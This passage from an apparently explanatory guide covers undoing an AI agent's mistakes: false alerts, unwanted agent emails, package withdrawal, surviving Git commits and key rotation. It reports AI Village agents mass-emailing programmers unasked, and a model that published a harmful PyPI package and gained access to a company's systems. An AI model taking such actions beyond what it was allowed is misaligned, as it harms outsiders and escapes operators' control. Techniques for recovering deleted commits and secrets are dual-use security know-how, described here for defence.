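Few organisations publish a minute-by-minute account of a correction, but one exists for the false missile alert of 13 January 2018 because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings.

Just after a shift change, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

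| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is real |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | It posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They call the federal emergency agency, FEMA, and agree on the type of message within 45 seconds of getting through |
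| 8:31 | An official starts to prepare the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it to phones and broadcasters |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from sending the alert again, but it did not remove the alert from screens or tell anyone that it was false. By 8:26, long before the correction arrived, so many people had called the agency that some could not get through. The governor did not repeat the agency's Twitter post until 8:24 because he did not know his password.

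Once the right people were on the phone, they took less than a minute to decide what kind of message to send. The agency spent most of the 38 minutes on work it could have done in advance. Staff took 20 minutes to begin discussing a correction on the system that had carried the alert, and another 14 to prepare and send it. Wiley explains the delay by saying that the agency had never considered that it might issue a false alert, so it had no procedure for correcting one.

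After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state's emergency management agency wrote a template for correcting a false alert and began requiring two officers for every alert and test. It also suspended missile drills and asked its supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) also describes a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds. The template probably matters more, since a faster cancellation would not have reached people who had already read the alert. The FCC later required broadcasters and other participants in the alert system to report a false alert within 24 hours of learning of it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

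The investigators also criticised the confirmation prompt because it was in effect just "Are you sure?", worded the same for a test as for a real alert, and did not show the text of the message. An approval step for an agent's emails can fail in the same way. A manager who sees only "Send this email?" has little chance of noticing a wrong price. The prompt should show the text and the number of recipients, and preferably the correct price from the company's records.

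### Unwanted emails from AI agents

A message can be unwanted without containing anything false. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers while anyone can watch. Around 25 December 2025, their goal was to perform random acts of kindness. By the project's own account, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took this to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received a thank-you message and posted a furious public response, which Gizmodo quoted. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained.

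Pike's post did not explain why the agent sent the email. Simon Willison, a programmer outside the project, loaded AI Village's public page for day 265 of the project and saved everything the site sent to his browser. He then used a coding agent to find Pike's name in the files and reconstruct the events that led to the email. He could do this only because the project publishes its agents' activity. Someone who receives a strange email from an ordinary company's agent has to ask the company what happened.

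After the complaints, the agents changed course and began building a prototype that let people opt in to such messages. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, Sage also told its agents in their prompt not to send unsolicited email, and said that they had only recently started mass-emailing. A prompt is a weak safeguard, because a model may misread an instruction or stop following it during a long run. Software that requires a person to approve every email to a new address would be more reliable, though slower.

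Neither change affected the hundreds of emails already in people's inboxes. Sage could have sent each recipient an apology, but that would have been another unsolicited email. It is usually better to send nothing more unless the recipient has asked for an explanation or needs to do something.

### When not to send a correction

The same reasoning applies to trivial errors. If 3,200 customers each spend 15 seconds on a correction, that adds up to more than 13 hours. A correction also shows the mistake to people who ignored the first email. If a company corrects every typo, customers learn to ignore its corrections, including important ones.

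One argument for correcting every error is that senders are poor judges of what is trivial. A wrong room number looks minor to the person who typed it, but not to a visitor who cannot find the meeting. A workable test for sending a correction is whether the error could change what a reasonable recipient does. A wrong price, date, address or instruction could, but a misspelt product name could not. On a web page, the company can fix even a typo, because the edit interrupts nobody.

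CrewAI users have reported emails being accidentally sent twice. If the email was correct, the second copy rarely needs a follow-up unless it asks for an action, such as a payment, because some recipients may act on it twice.

### When someone has already relied on the mistake

A correction changes what people believe from the moment they read it. It does not necessarily release the company from what it said before.

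After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fares within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

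In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ruled for Moffatt on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but Rivers found that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site over another or to check them against each other. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The airline could not deduct the $200 coupon it had offered, because there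 was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a customer who paid more because of a false statement, whereas the customers in the example run want to pay less. But its reasoning on reliance suggests that a company cannot count on a correction that the customer has not seen, even if it was one click away.

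In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, an advertised price is generally an invitation to order, not a binding offer, so the seller can refuse an order it has not yet accepted. Consumer-protection law may still penalise a misleading price. After accepting the order, the seller usually has to honour the price. The main exception is a mistake that the buyer noticed or should have noticed. This resembles the reasoning in the Citibank case, where the lenders had seen enough warning signs to ask questions.

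### The 3,200 notices

The size of the mistake therefore matters. A price of $89 instead of $98 would not make a customer suspicious. If the agent had written $9.80, an existing customer who usually pays $98 would have good reason to doubt it, and the company would have a better argument for cancelling the orders.

Suppose 40 customers order before they see the correction, and the company's website accepts their orders automatically. If the correct price is $98, honouring a mistaken price of $89 costs the company 40 × $9 = $360, which is less than a dispute with even one customer is likely to cost. Honouring $9.80 would cost 40 × $88.20 = $3,528, so the company might instead cancel the orders at once, refund any payments and explain the mistake, perhaps with a discount. A customer who had already bought something else that works only with the product would have a stronger complaint than one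 who had only placed an order.

The operator can send the correction to the first 3,000 customers as soon as someone has checked it, without waiting for news of the last batch of 200. The 6 p.m. deadline gives people time to read the correction and limits how long the company must sell at the lower price.

The blog needs its own correction, because the company does not know who has read the post. It should change the price on the page and add a line saying that an earlier version was wrong, so that a reader who remembers $89 knows which price is correct. The company also cannot identify the people to whom customers forwarded the email. If one of them orders at $89, the company has to decide whether to honour a price it never sent them.

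## What has an action already set off by the time it is undone?

Software often reacts to an action within seconds, while a customer may take hours to act on a wrong price. In the example run, the agent's push led to a published package within minutes. The agent never asked for that package, and removing the commit would not withdraw it.

### How one action starts others

A webhook is an automatic message that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a push or a payment. An event queue is a list where a service records each event for other programs to read at their own pace. Developers call a program that receives events a consumer. A scheduled job runs at a fixed time on whatever data it finds, so a nightly report can pick up a mistake from that morning. Other agents can react too. A customer's purchasing agent might read the $89 email and place an order before any person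 sees it.

Suppose an agent enters an order by mistake. The sales system sends an "order created" event, which prompts the warehouse software to reserve stock and the accounting software to email an invoice. Later the operator deletes the order. If the sales system sends no event for deletions, the stock stays reserved and the customer has an invoice for an order that no longer exists. If it does send one, the warehouse can release the stock, but the event may also trigger a cancellation email to the customer.

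Undoing a push can also trigger the pipeline again, because the operator may do it by pushing a new commit that removes the agent's changes. If the pipeline gives every build a new version number, it then publishes a second package. Before undoing an action, the operator should therefore pause any automation that reacts to it.

Events can also arrive twice or late. Many services resend a message if they get no confirmation, and the receiver can use an event's identifier to discard repeats, just as a bank uses an idempotency key. Late events need a different safeguard. Suppose a company's price system sends "the price is $89" to a reseller whose server is down. The company corrects the price to $98, and the reseller's server is running again in time to receive the correction. Ten minutes later the sender retries the first message, and the reseller's price goes back to $89. If each event carries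 a version number, the reseller's software can ignore the $89 message (version 7) because it has already applied the $98 one (version 8).

A cancellation can arrive before the order it cancels. The service receiving these events finds nothing to cancel, then creates the order when the order event arrives. To prevent this, it has to store the cancellation and check new orders against it.

### From the push to other companies' builds

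The table gives invented times for the chain in the example run, assuming that the pipeline publishes version 2.4.1 of a package that other companies already use and that the build copies the cloud key into that version. A package registry stores packages and supplies them to the programs that install them.

| Time | Event | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | The agent pushes the commit, and the hosting service sends a webhook to the pipeline | Holding the push in an outbox |
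| 10:04 | The pipeline builds and tests the code | A scan for secrets, or a person cancelling the build |
| 10:07 | The pipeline publishes version 2.4.1 on a registry | A rule that a person must approve each release |
| 10:08 | Mirrors, which are servers that copy the registry, download it | Nothing that the company controls |
| 10:10 | A customer's build installs the newest version | A lock file or a waiting period at the customer |
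| 10:40 | The operator finds the package and withdraws it | |
| 02:00 | Another customer's nightly build asks for the newest version | The withdrawal at 10:40 |

The restore at 10:12 comes in the middle of this chain and stops none of it. Before 10:07 the company could have prevented the release. Requiring a person's approval at that point probably gives the most protection for the effort, because the reviewer has to check only releases, not every push. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry for packages written in the programming language Python, recommends such a review.

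After 10:07 the result depends on other companies' settings. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package a project uses, so a new release does not reach the project until somebody updates the file. A dependency cooldown makes the installer skip releases younger than, for example, three days. That gives people time to find a bad release, but it can delay urgent security fixes.

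The PyPI report shows how fast a release can spread without these precautions. Attackers had added credential-stealing code to new versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models. PyPI blocked those versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installs took the newest version automatically, based on LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. The true share may be lower, since mirrors and security scanners also download new releases.

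Most packages spread more slowly. If the company's package has 10,000 installs a week, or about one a minute, and 45 per cent of them take the newest version, then version 2.4.1 reaches about 15 machines between 10:07 and 10:40. However, probably nobody would report the company's package, because it works normally, whereas PyPI received 13 malware reports about LiteLLM, the first after 79 minutes.

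### Withdrawing a package

Removing a package can do more damage than leaving it in place. In 2016 a developer deleted all his packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, after a dispute over a package's name. One of them, left-pad, was about a dozen lines long, but thousands of open-source projects used it, so builds failed across the web. npm republished it and then tightened its rules, as Denbraver (2025) recounts in *Package deletion policies*.

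Under the current npm policy, an owner can unpublish a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After 72 hours, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can reverse the removal or use the same version number again. If a package does not qualify, its owner can deprecate it, which leaves it available but shows a warning at every install. In the example run, the operator acts after 33 minutes, but npm would still refuse to unpublish the company's package if another public package depended on it.

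Woodruff and Challande (2024) found in *PEP 763*, a formal proposal to Python's developers, that 9 of 13 package registries restricted deletion while PyPI did not. They proposed a 72-hour limit on deletion but withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after the discussion suggested that such proposals might be the wrong place to set PyPI's policies.

PyPI's *Yanking* describes a gentler alternative to deleting a release. The owner can mark the release as yanked, and installers then skip it unless a project asks for exactly that version. The owner can also remove the mark. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* explains that yanking is meant to stop a person from installing the file today while letting a computer that is still following an old instruction install it.

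| Step | Projects that take the newest version | Projects fixed to version 2.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecate on npm | May still get 2.4.1, with a warning | Get 2.4.1, with a warning |
| Unpublish on npm | Get another version | Builds usually fail |
| Yank on PyPI | Get another version | Still get 2.4.1 |
| Delete the release on PyPI | Get another version | Builds usually fail |
| Publish a clean version 2.4.2 | Get 2.4.2 | Still get 2.4.1 |

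Customers can get a replacement only through a new release, which reaches those who always take the newest version the same way the mistake did. The operator should remove the key from the code before switching the pipeline back on, or version 2.4.2 will contain it too.

Deleting a whole project on PyPI, rather than one release, carries an extra risk because anyone can then register its name. This happened to a package called umap, according to *Lock the Ghost* (2026), an article from Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at. The new owner could publish under the old version number, because PyPI prevents people from reusing file names but not version numbers. A project that installs the package by name could then get a stranger's code.

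### Copies that outlast the original

Kamil Mankowski, who wrote the CERT.at article, tested whether a deleted package could still be installed. He published a package on PyPI's test site, added it to a project, had the Python package manager uv write a lock file, and then deleted the package. An ordinary install failed, but an install from the lock file succeeded. PyPI had removed the package from its index but kept the file, and the lock file linked directly to it. Of the four package managers he tested, only uv skipped the index in this way.

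Mankowski also found more than 1,000 downloads in 2026 of a legitimate umap version that its author had deleted about two months before the year began. Most came from uv's lock files. The other deleted packages he checked had few downloads, so he suspects that the problem is small in practice. However, many deleted files remain available. In *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, Marshall (2026) reports recovering 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages. He worked out their addresses from a public dataset that, according to PyPI's documentation, keeps its entries after a deletion. He says PyPI erases the files themselves only when someone reports personal data in them.

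PyPI does not control the copies on mirrors. One outside service, piwheels, aims to build its own version of every PyPI release for the Raspberry Pi, a small computer. Its post *Removing never-accessed files* (2026) announced its first deletions, which cover only files that it built before 2026 and that nobody has ever downloaded. An older npm support post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, counted several thousand mirrors and called published data "irreversibly public". The programming language Go has a central server that copies each published package, and Denbraver notes that package authors cannot delete the copy. Build servers and developers' laptops often keep copies too, to avoid downloading a package each time.

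### Tracing what followed

Before compensating for anything, the operator needs a list of what the agent's actions started. A correlation identifier helps with this. It is a value that the first service creates and that every later service copies into its own records. The method is as follows:

1. Take an action from the effect log and find its identifier. For a push, this can be the commit's hash, the code that Git uses to identify the commit.
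2. Read the sender's delivery log, which lists the webhooks it sent and how each receiver responded. A failed delivery matters too, because the sender may try again.
3. Search each receiver's records for the identifier. The pipeline's records should show which build used the commit and which version it published.
4. Treat each result as a new action and repeat the search until it finds nothing more.
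5. Check the list of subscribers, meaning every address that receives the webhooks, every program that reads the queue and every scheduled job that uses the data. A consumer that does not copy the identifier will appear only here.

In the example run, the search leads from the commit to the build and then to version 2.4.1. It should also cover the payment, because the supplier's software may have marked the invoice as paid and released an order for shipping. If the company later reversed the payment, the warehouse might not find out.

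The company can then send compensating events, such as "order cancelled". Each consumer needs code to handle the event, and warehouse software that recognises only "order created" will ignore it. The consumer also needs a record of what it did in response to the original event. Without one, the warehouse software cannot tell how much stock to release.

Package registries have a few standard signals of this kind. Besides the yank mark, PyPI publishes a status for each project, such as "archived" or "quarantined", that installers and mirrors can read. These signals depend on software that checks them and on people who notice the result. The makers of Codecov, a tool that measures how well tests cover a program, had long marked its PyPI package as deprecated before they deleted it in April 2023. Woodruff and Challande report that many users had missed the warnings in their automated build logs,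 and the deletion broke those builds.

### When the consumers are unknown

An action's effects can be traced only as far as the first organisation that does not share its records. Another old post from npm gives the example of a consultancy that has used a package in its private applications for years. The registry doesn't count those applications as dependants, so its list of the package's dependants would be empty.

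PyPI cannot compile even a complete list of public dependants. Many Python packages determine their dependencies by running their own code, and PyPI would have to run that code, which could be malicious, to learn what they depend on. A list can also include dependants that do not matter. Woodruff and Challande describe an npm package named "everything" that depended on every public package in the registry, which prevented owners from unpublishing their packages.

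Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a harmful package on PyPI during a misconfigured test. The model had concluded that the registry was part of a simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them. The package gave the model access to more of that company's systems, and removing the package from PyPI did not undo that access or the earlier runs.

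Anthropic discovered the incident only when it reviewed old test records in late July, and it began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two organisations across all three incidents in its report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic did not say who ran the other 14 systems.

If a company cannot identify the consumers, it has to publish a notice and hope they see it. It can explain the problem on the package's page and submit an advisory to a public database that security scanners compare with the packages a project uses. Mankowski advises companies to make sure their scanners also read lock files, since a harmful package may appear nowhere else.

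The notice should tell recipients what they have to do, which may be more than switching versions. After attackers hijacked the Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, PyPI blocked their first malicious version within 31 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimated about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate, and warned that downgrading was not enough because the code had probably already stolen passwords and keys from the machines it ran on.

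The package in the example run is easier to deal with because it contains the company's own key and does nothing to the machines that install it. Once the company revokes the key, the key is useless in the copies of version 2.4.1 on mirrors and in lock files, so the company does not need to find them all.

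## Why do pushed commits survive a force-push or a deleted repository?

The package, the builds and the leaked key all trace back to one commit, which is still in the company's public repository. The operator may want to delete the commit even after revoking the key. A quick web search turns up two commands that remove it from the project's visible history but don't delete it.

### Commits and branches

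Git stores a project as a collection of objects. A commit is an object that records the state of the project's files, a message, and the ID of its parent, the commit before it. Git computes each commit's ID as a 40-character hash of these contents. According to *Git's Core Data Model*, an object never changes once it exists. To alter a commit, Git has to create a new one with a different hash. It must then replace every later commit too, because each contains its parent's hash.

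A branch, such as `main`, is a name that points to one commit, and Git moves it forward when somebody adds a commit. Git finds the rest of the history by following each commit to its parent. A tag also names a commit but normally doesn't move, and developers often use tags to mark releases. Git's documentation calls an object reachable if Git can get to it from a branch, a tag or another reference. Unreachable objects stay in storage until a clean-up called garbage collection deletes them.

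An ordinary push adds commits to the end of a branch on the server. A force-push points the branch at whatever commit the sender chooses, even if that drops commits from the branch's history.

Suppose the company's repository is on GitHub, the best-known host for Git repositories. The agent's commit is `b7d41c9` and its parent is `3e90fa2`. The restored sandbox's `main` already points to `3e90fa2`, because the sandbox is back in its 10:00 state. After pausing the pipeline, the operator runs:

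```
git fetch origin
git push --force-with-lease origin main
```

The first command updates the sandbox's record of the server's branches, and the second moves the server's `main` back to `3e90fa2`. With the "lease" option, Git refuses the push if the server has changed since the last fetch, which protects colleagues' work. Without the fetch, Git would refuse this push too, because the restored sandbox has no record of the agent's own push. On a computer that had not been rolled back, the operator would first run `git reset --hard HEAD~1` to move the local branch back by one commit.

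A stranger can now check the result on another computer:

```
git clone REPOSITORY shop
cd shop
git log --oneline
git fetch origin FULL-HASH-OF-b7d41c9
git show FETCH_HEAD
```

The log starts at `3e90fa2` and doesn't include the agent's commit. But the next command downloads that commit by its hash, and the last one prints its changes, including the cloud key.

### Where the commit remains

GitHub also shows the commit on its website to anyone who puts the hash in the URL, with a notice at the top that the commit does not belong to any branch of the repository. Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, found that the first four digits of the hash are enough if no other commit starts with them. There are only 65,536 four-digit combinations, and GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, estimates that trying them all takes about half a day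 per repository. Larger repositories need longer prefixes. One commit in Leon's article needs six digits, and trying every six-digit combination at the same speed would take about 128 days.

Other references can keep the commit reachable. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, and for each one GitHub keeps a reference that users cannot change. If the agent's commit had reached `main` through a pull request, that reference would still point to it after the force-push. The release pipeline may also have tagged the commit as version 2.4.1, and then the operator has to delete the tag too.

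Anyone who cloned the repository or updated a copy of it between the push and the force-push has the commit on their own computer. The company's build server fetched the code at 10:04 and may have kept its copy. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, probably has the commit if it visited the repository in that interval.

### Deleted forks and deleted repositories

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, connected to the original. To save space, GitHub stores the commits of a repository and all its forks together as one network, while each repository keeps its own references. A commit pushed to any of them may therefore be readable through the others by its hash.

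Joe Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, a tool for finding secrets in code. In 2024 he showed what this storage does to deleted data:

- He committed code to a fork and deleted the fork. The commit still opened through the original repository.
- He forked a repository, added a commit to the original, and deleted the original. The commit still opened through the fork, although nobody had ever copied it there.
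- He made a private repository public while keeping a private fork of it. Commits made in the fork before the change were now readable through the public repository.

Truffle Security found 40 valid keys in deleted forks of three often-forked repositories belonging to one large AI company. These repositories were likely places to find keys, so the result shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. In another case, Leon told a technology company that it had published an employee's private key. The company immediately deleted the repository, but he could still open the commit through a fork.

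GitHub designed its storage this way and documents the behaviour. According to GitHub's *Forks*, commits can remain accessible in the network after somebody deletes a fork. If the owner deletes a public repository, an active public fork becomes the network's new main repository. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, written for an older version of its server software, also confirms the private-fork case.

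Deleting the company's repository could therefore make things worse. If a stranger forked it last year, the agent's commit could remain readable through that fork, and the company would no longer control the repository it needs to clean up. Making the repository private would not help much either, because its public forks would stay public.

### How strangers find the hash

GitHub publishes a feed of events in public repositories. Each push event gives the hash that the branch pointed to before the push and the hash it points to afterwards. For the example run, the feed would contain:

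| Event | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's push | `3e90fa2` | `b7d41c9` |
| The operator's force-push | `b7d41c9` | `3e90fa2` |

The second event contains the hash of the commit that the operator tried to hide. Neodyme's *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them* reports that if an owner makes a private repository public, the feed also lists pushes made while it was private.

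GH Archive saves the feed hour by hour. It is mainly an index of hashes, and GitHub still supplies the code. In 2025 the security researcher Sharon Brizinov used the archive to search for deleted secrets across all of GitHub. At the time, push events also listed the commits that each push added. A force-push that only moves a branch back adds none, so its list was empty. *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* describes how he selected every such event since 2020, fetched the commit from before the push, and ran the secret scanner TruffleHog on it and the commits behind it.

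Brizinov reports finding thousands of secrets that still worked. He earned about $25,000 in bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. The most common secrets were MongoDB database passwords, but many of those came from students' side projects. GitHub access tokens and Amazon cloud keys earned the most. One token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, networking software used by Google, IBM and many others. An attacker could have used it to alter Istio's releases, but the Istio team revoked the token soon after he reported it.

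Leon, in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, sampled 1,500 repositories and found that each of these force-pushes led to an average of 3.68 unreferenced commits. GH Archive contains about 15 million such pushes, so tens of millions of these commits are probably still accessible. Most presumably contain nothing sensitive, since people also move branches back for ordinary reasons.

The figures for secrets are less certain. Leon writes that Brizinov found "hundreds" of live secrets, and neither gives an exact count. The bounty total depends on which companies pay for reports, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the leaks could have caused. The search also missed private repositories and any force-push that replaced a bad commit with a corrected one, because the list of commits for such a push is not empty. These pushes are probably common, since a developer who notices a key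 in a file will often remove it and push the corrected version.

Brizinov believes that GitHub keeps unreferenced commits forever, though he is guessing at the reason. Leon found that some were gone. GitHub's server returned an error when his tool requested them, and he attributes their removal to routine garbage collection or a request to GitHub's support team. Still, Brizinov could open one commit ten years after its owner had removed it, so a company can't count on GitHub deleting an unreferenced commit on its own.

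### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub has changed the events feed twice since Leon's 2024 article. Since 30 January 2025, users can query only the last 30 days of events instead of 90 (GitHub, *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed*, 2024). This does little to hide old hashes, because GH Archive keeps its own copy of the events.

On 7 October 2025 GitHub removed commit summaries and counts from push events. GitHub (2025) gave speed as the reason, not security. Brizinov's filter no longer works on new events because it relied on the list of commits. But according to GitHub's current documentation, push events still include the hashes from before and after each push. In the example run, anyone who compares the two events can see that the branch went back to an earlier commit. Searching all of GitHub now takes more work, because a searcher often has to look up whether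 the commit from before a push is still part of the branch. Searching one company's repositories is still easy.

The October change may have made quick clean-ups less useful. GitHub wrote that events, which could previously take up to eight hours to appear, would now be available almost immediately. Even if an operator force-pushes within ten minutes, the hash has probably already been published.

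Short hashes still seem to work. *GitHub private repo access control can be circumvented in certain cases* (2020) described accessing commits with only the first four digits of their hash, and Brizinov was still using this method in 2025. The only restriction GitHub has announced, in 2021, doesn't affect such access. It requires workflows in GitHub Actions, its automation service, to give the full hash when they refer to a shared action.

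### GitHub's removal procedure

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* starts with revoking any exposed secret, because that may solve the problem by itself. If it does not, the procedure is as follows:

1. *Rewrite the history on a local copy.* A tool called git-filter-repo creates new versions of the affected commits without the sensitive file or text. It also lists the pull requests that the change will affect. Until the next step the user can still abandon the rewrite by deleting the local copy.
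2. *Force-push every branch and tag.* GitHub rejects the part of the push that covers pull requests, because users cannot change those references.
3. *Clean up the other copies.* Colleagues delete their clones and make new ones, or follow a longer procedure to clean them. Owners of forks remove the data or delete the fork.
4. *Ask GitHub Support to purge the rest.* The request gives the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the first changed commit. Support then deletes the affected pull requests or removes their references to the data, runs garbage collection, and removes the cached pages.

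The third step has to come before the fourth because Support purges the data only if no fork still refers to it. GitHub's version of the guide for companies that host its software themselves explains that garbage collection deletes only commits that nothing refers to, so a reference from a single branch, tag, pull request or fork anywhere in the network can prevent a commit's deletion. Administrators of these servers can list the remaining references and run the clean-up without asking GitHub.

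| Copy of the commit | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Branches and tags | The company |
| Pull requests and cached pages | GitHub Support |
| Forks | Each fork's owner |
| Clones | Each clone's owner |
| Outside archives | The archive |

GitHub says it cannot remove data from other people's clones or give out fork owners' contact details. GitHub's *Understanding connections between repositories* describes a list that the company can use to find forks. The list cannot include a copy that somebody downloaded and uploaded to another host.

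Support will also refuse a request if the data is not sensitive, or if replacing a credential would remove the risk. This rules out most leaked keys. In the example run, the company can revoke the cloud key, so Support would probably not remove `b7d41c9`. If the agent had committed the list of 480 people's names and addresses, there would be nothing to revoke, and Support would have a good reason to help.

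### Bitbucket

Bitbucket, a competing host owned by Atlassian, has much the same problem. Atlassian's *What to do if you've committed sensitive data* tells users to assume that anyone could already have copied the data and to change every exposed credential immediately. To remove the data, the user rewrites the history, usually with BFG Repo-Cleaner, force-pushes the result and opens a support case. Atlassian's staff then remove the remaining references and run garbage collection.

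By default, BFG leaves the newest commit unchanged so that the clean-up doesn't break a working product. In the example run the key is in the newest commit, so BFG would leave it in place unless the operator changed this setting. Atlassian's staff also delete every pull request whose source branch contains the data, so users have to save any descriptions and comments they want to keep. Atlassian does not list GitHub's condition that replacing the credential must be insufficient, but it advises users to avoid rewriting history if they can.

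In January 2026, a Bitbucket user reported that old commits still opened through direct links after the repository's history was rewritten (rfeisp, 2026, *Rewritten history still visible*). This is only one forum post, but it fits Atlassian's explanation that commits can stay on the server until the company's staff remove them.

### What a rewrite costs

The disruption from rewriting history depends mostly on how many commits follow the bad one. If the operator force-pushes a few minutes after the agent's push, no commits follow the bad one, so no other hash changes. If the company finds the key a month later, after 200 more commits, a rewrite replaces all 201. Any program that refers to an old hash may then fail, including other projects' workflows that use the company's shared actions.

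A rewrite also damages the project's records. GitHub can no longer show the changes in affected closed pull requests, and comments on open ones may disappear. Developers can sign commits to prove who made them, but a signature is valid only for the original hash. By default, git-filter-repo removes these signatures, even from commits older than the leak. Many teams block force-pushes to important branches, so they must turn that protection off for the clean-up.

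Colleagues can easily undo the clean-up by accident. If one of them has an old clone and runs the usual `git pull` followed by `git push`, the removed commits return to the server. Any sandbox checkpoint saved between the agent's push and the clean-up also contains the commit, so an agent restored from it next week could push the commit again. If the restore at 10:12 started a new sandbox, the original sandbox contains the commit too. The company should delete these copies, or at least make sure that nobody pushes from them.

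Rewriting the history can draw attention to the data. Anyone with an older clone can see that the two histories no longer match and compare them to find exactly what the company removed.

GitHub advises that rewriting the Git history may not be worth the trouble once someone has revoked the secret. Rewriting makes more sense for data that nobody can revoke, such as personal details. If a commit is merely wrong, a new commit that reverses its changes is enough, though the old version stays in the history.

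In the example run, an early force-push is still reasonable. It has almost no downside while the agent's commit is the newest, and it keeps the key out of new clones. But the operator should revoke the key first, because the force-push itself creates an event that points to the commit.

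## What does replacing a leaked credential repair?

Anyone who already has the cloud key can still use it after a force-push, so the company has to rotate the key. *Rotation* means replacing a credential, such as a key, password or token, with a new one and revoking the old one so that the issuing service stops accepting it.

Shutting off the source of a leak does not revoke the leaked credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a search for company servers that anyone could read without a password. About 18 per cent of the exposed Docker registries, which store packaged software, went offline within weeks, but some of their leaked credentials still worked afterwards.

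### Rotating the cloud key

Suppose the company's cloud provider is AWS. An AWS access key consists of an ID, which appears in the provider's logs, and a secret, which proves that the sender of a request has the key. Keys usually belong to an IAM user, which is an identity inside the company's account with its own permissions. The company's online shop, its nightly backup and its release pipeline all use the leaked key. The operator rotates it as follows:

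1. *Issue a replacement.* Each IAM user can have two keys, so the old and new ones can work side by side. AWS shows the new secret only once, so the operator has to save it immediately.
2. *Move the services that use the key.* The operator gives the new key to the shop, the backup and the pipeline, and checks that each one works.
3. *Revoke the old key.* The operator first deactivates it, which is reversible, in case a forgotten program still needs it.
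4. *Read the usage logs from the moment of exposure.* The agent pushed the key at 10:03, so the search starts there, not at the restore. CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to an account, can list everything that anyone did with a given key ID.
5. *Remove anything a stranger created with the key,* such as users, other keys or servers.
6. *Delete the old key.* Nobody can recover it after that.

AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* also describes a "last used" date for each key. If the old key's date still changes after step 2, either the company has missed a program that uses it or a stranger is using the key. The IP address in the CloudTrail entry usually shows which.

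### Revoke first or replace first?

These steps keep the shop running, but the leaked key also works until step 3. Kruse, an AWS engineer, explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* (last dated update 2014) that the right order depends on what the key can do. The company should disable the key promptly if it can read and change sensitive data, but can move its programs first if the key can only read data meant for publication. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its staff to delete the whole IAM user first, then inform the team that used it and create new credentials.

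If moving the three programs takes 20 minutes, revoking the key first could take the shop offline for that long. The backup runs at night, so it wouldn't be affected. Replacing the key first gives a stranger another 20 minutes to use it. The company can estimate the cost of an outage, but the harm from a powerful key is harder to predict, because someone could delete the shop's data or run up a very large bill. Revoking first is usually right for a key in a public repository, unless the outage would itself be dangerous, as it might be in a hospital.

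According to AWS, when it finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy that blocks certain risky actions, opens a support case and emails the account's security contact. It leaves the key active so that the customer's systems keep running. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the policy still permits many damaging actions, so the operator should not treat a quarantined key as a revoked one.

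### How quickly strangers use a key

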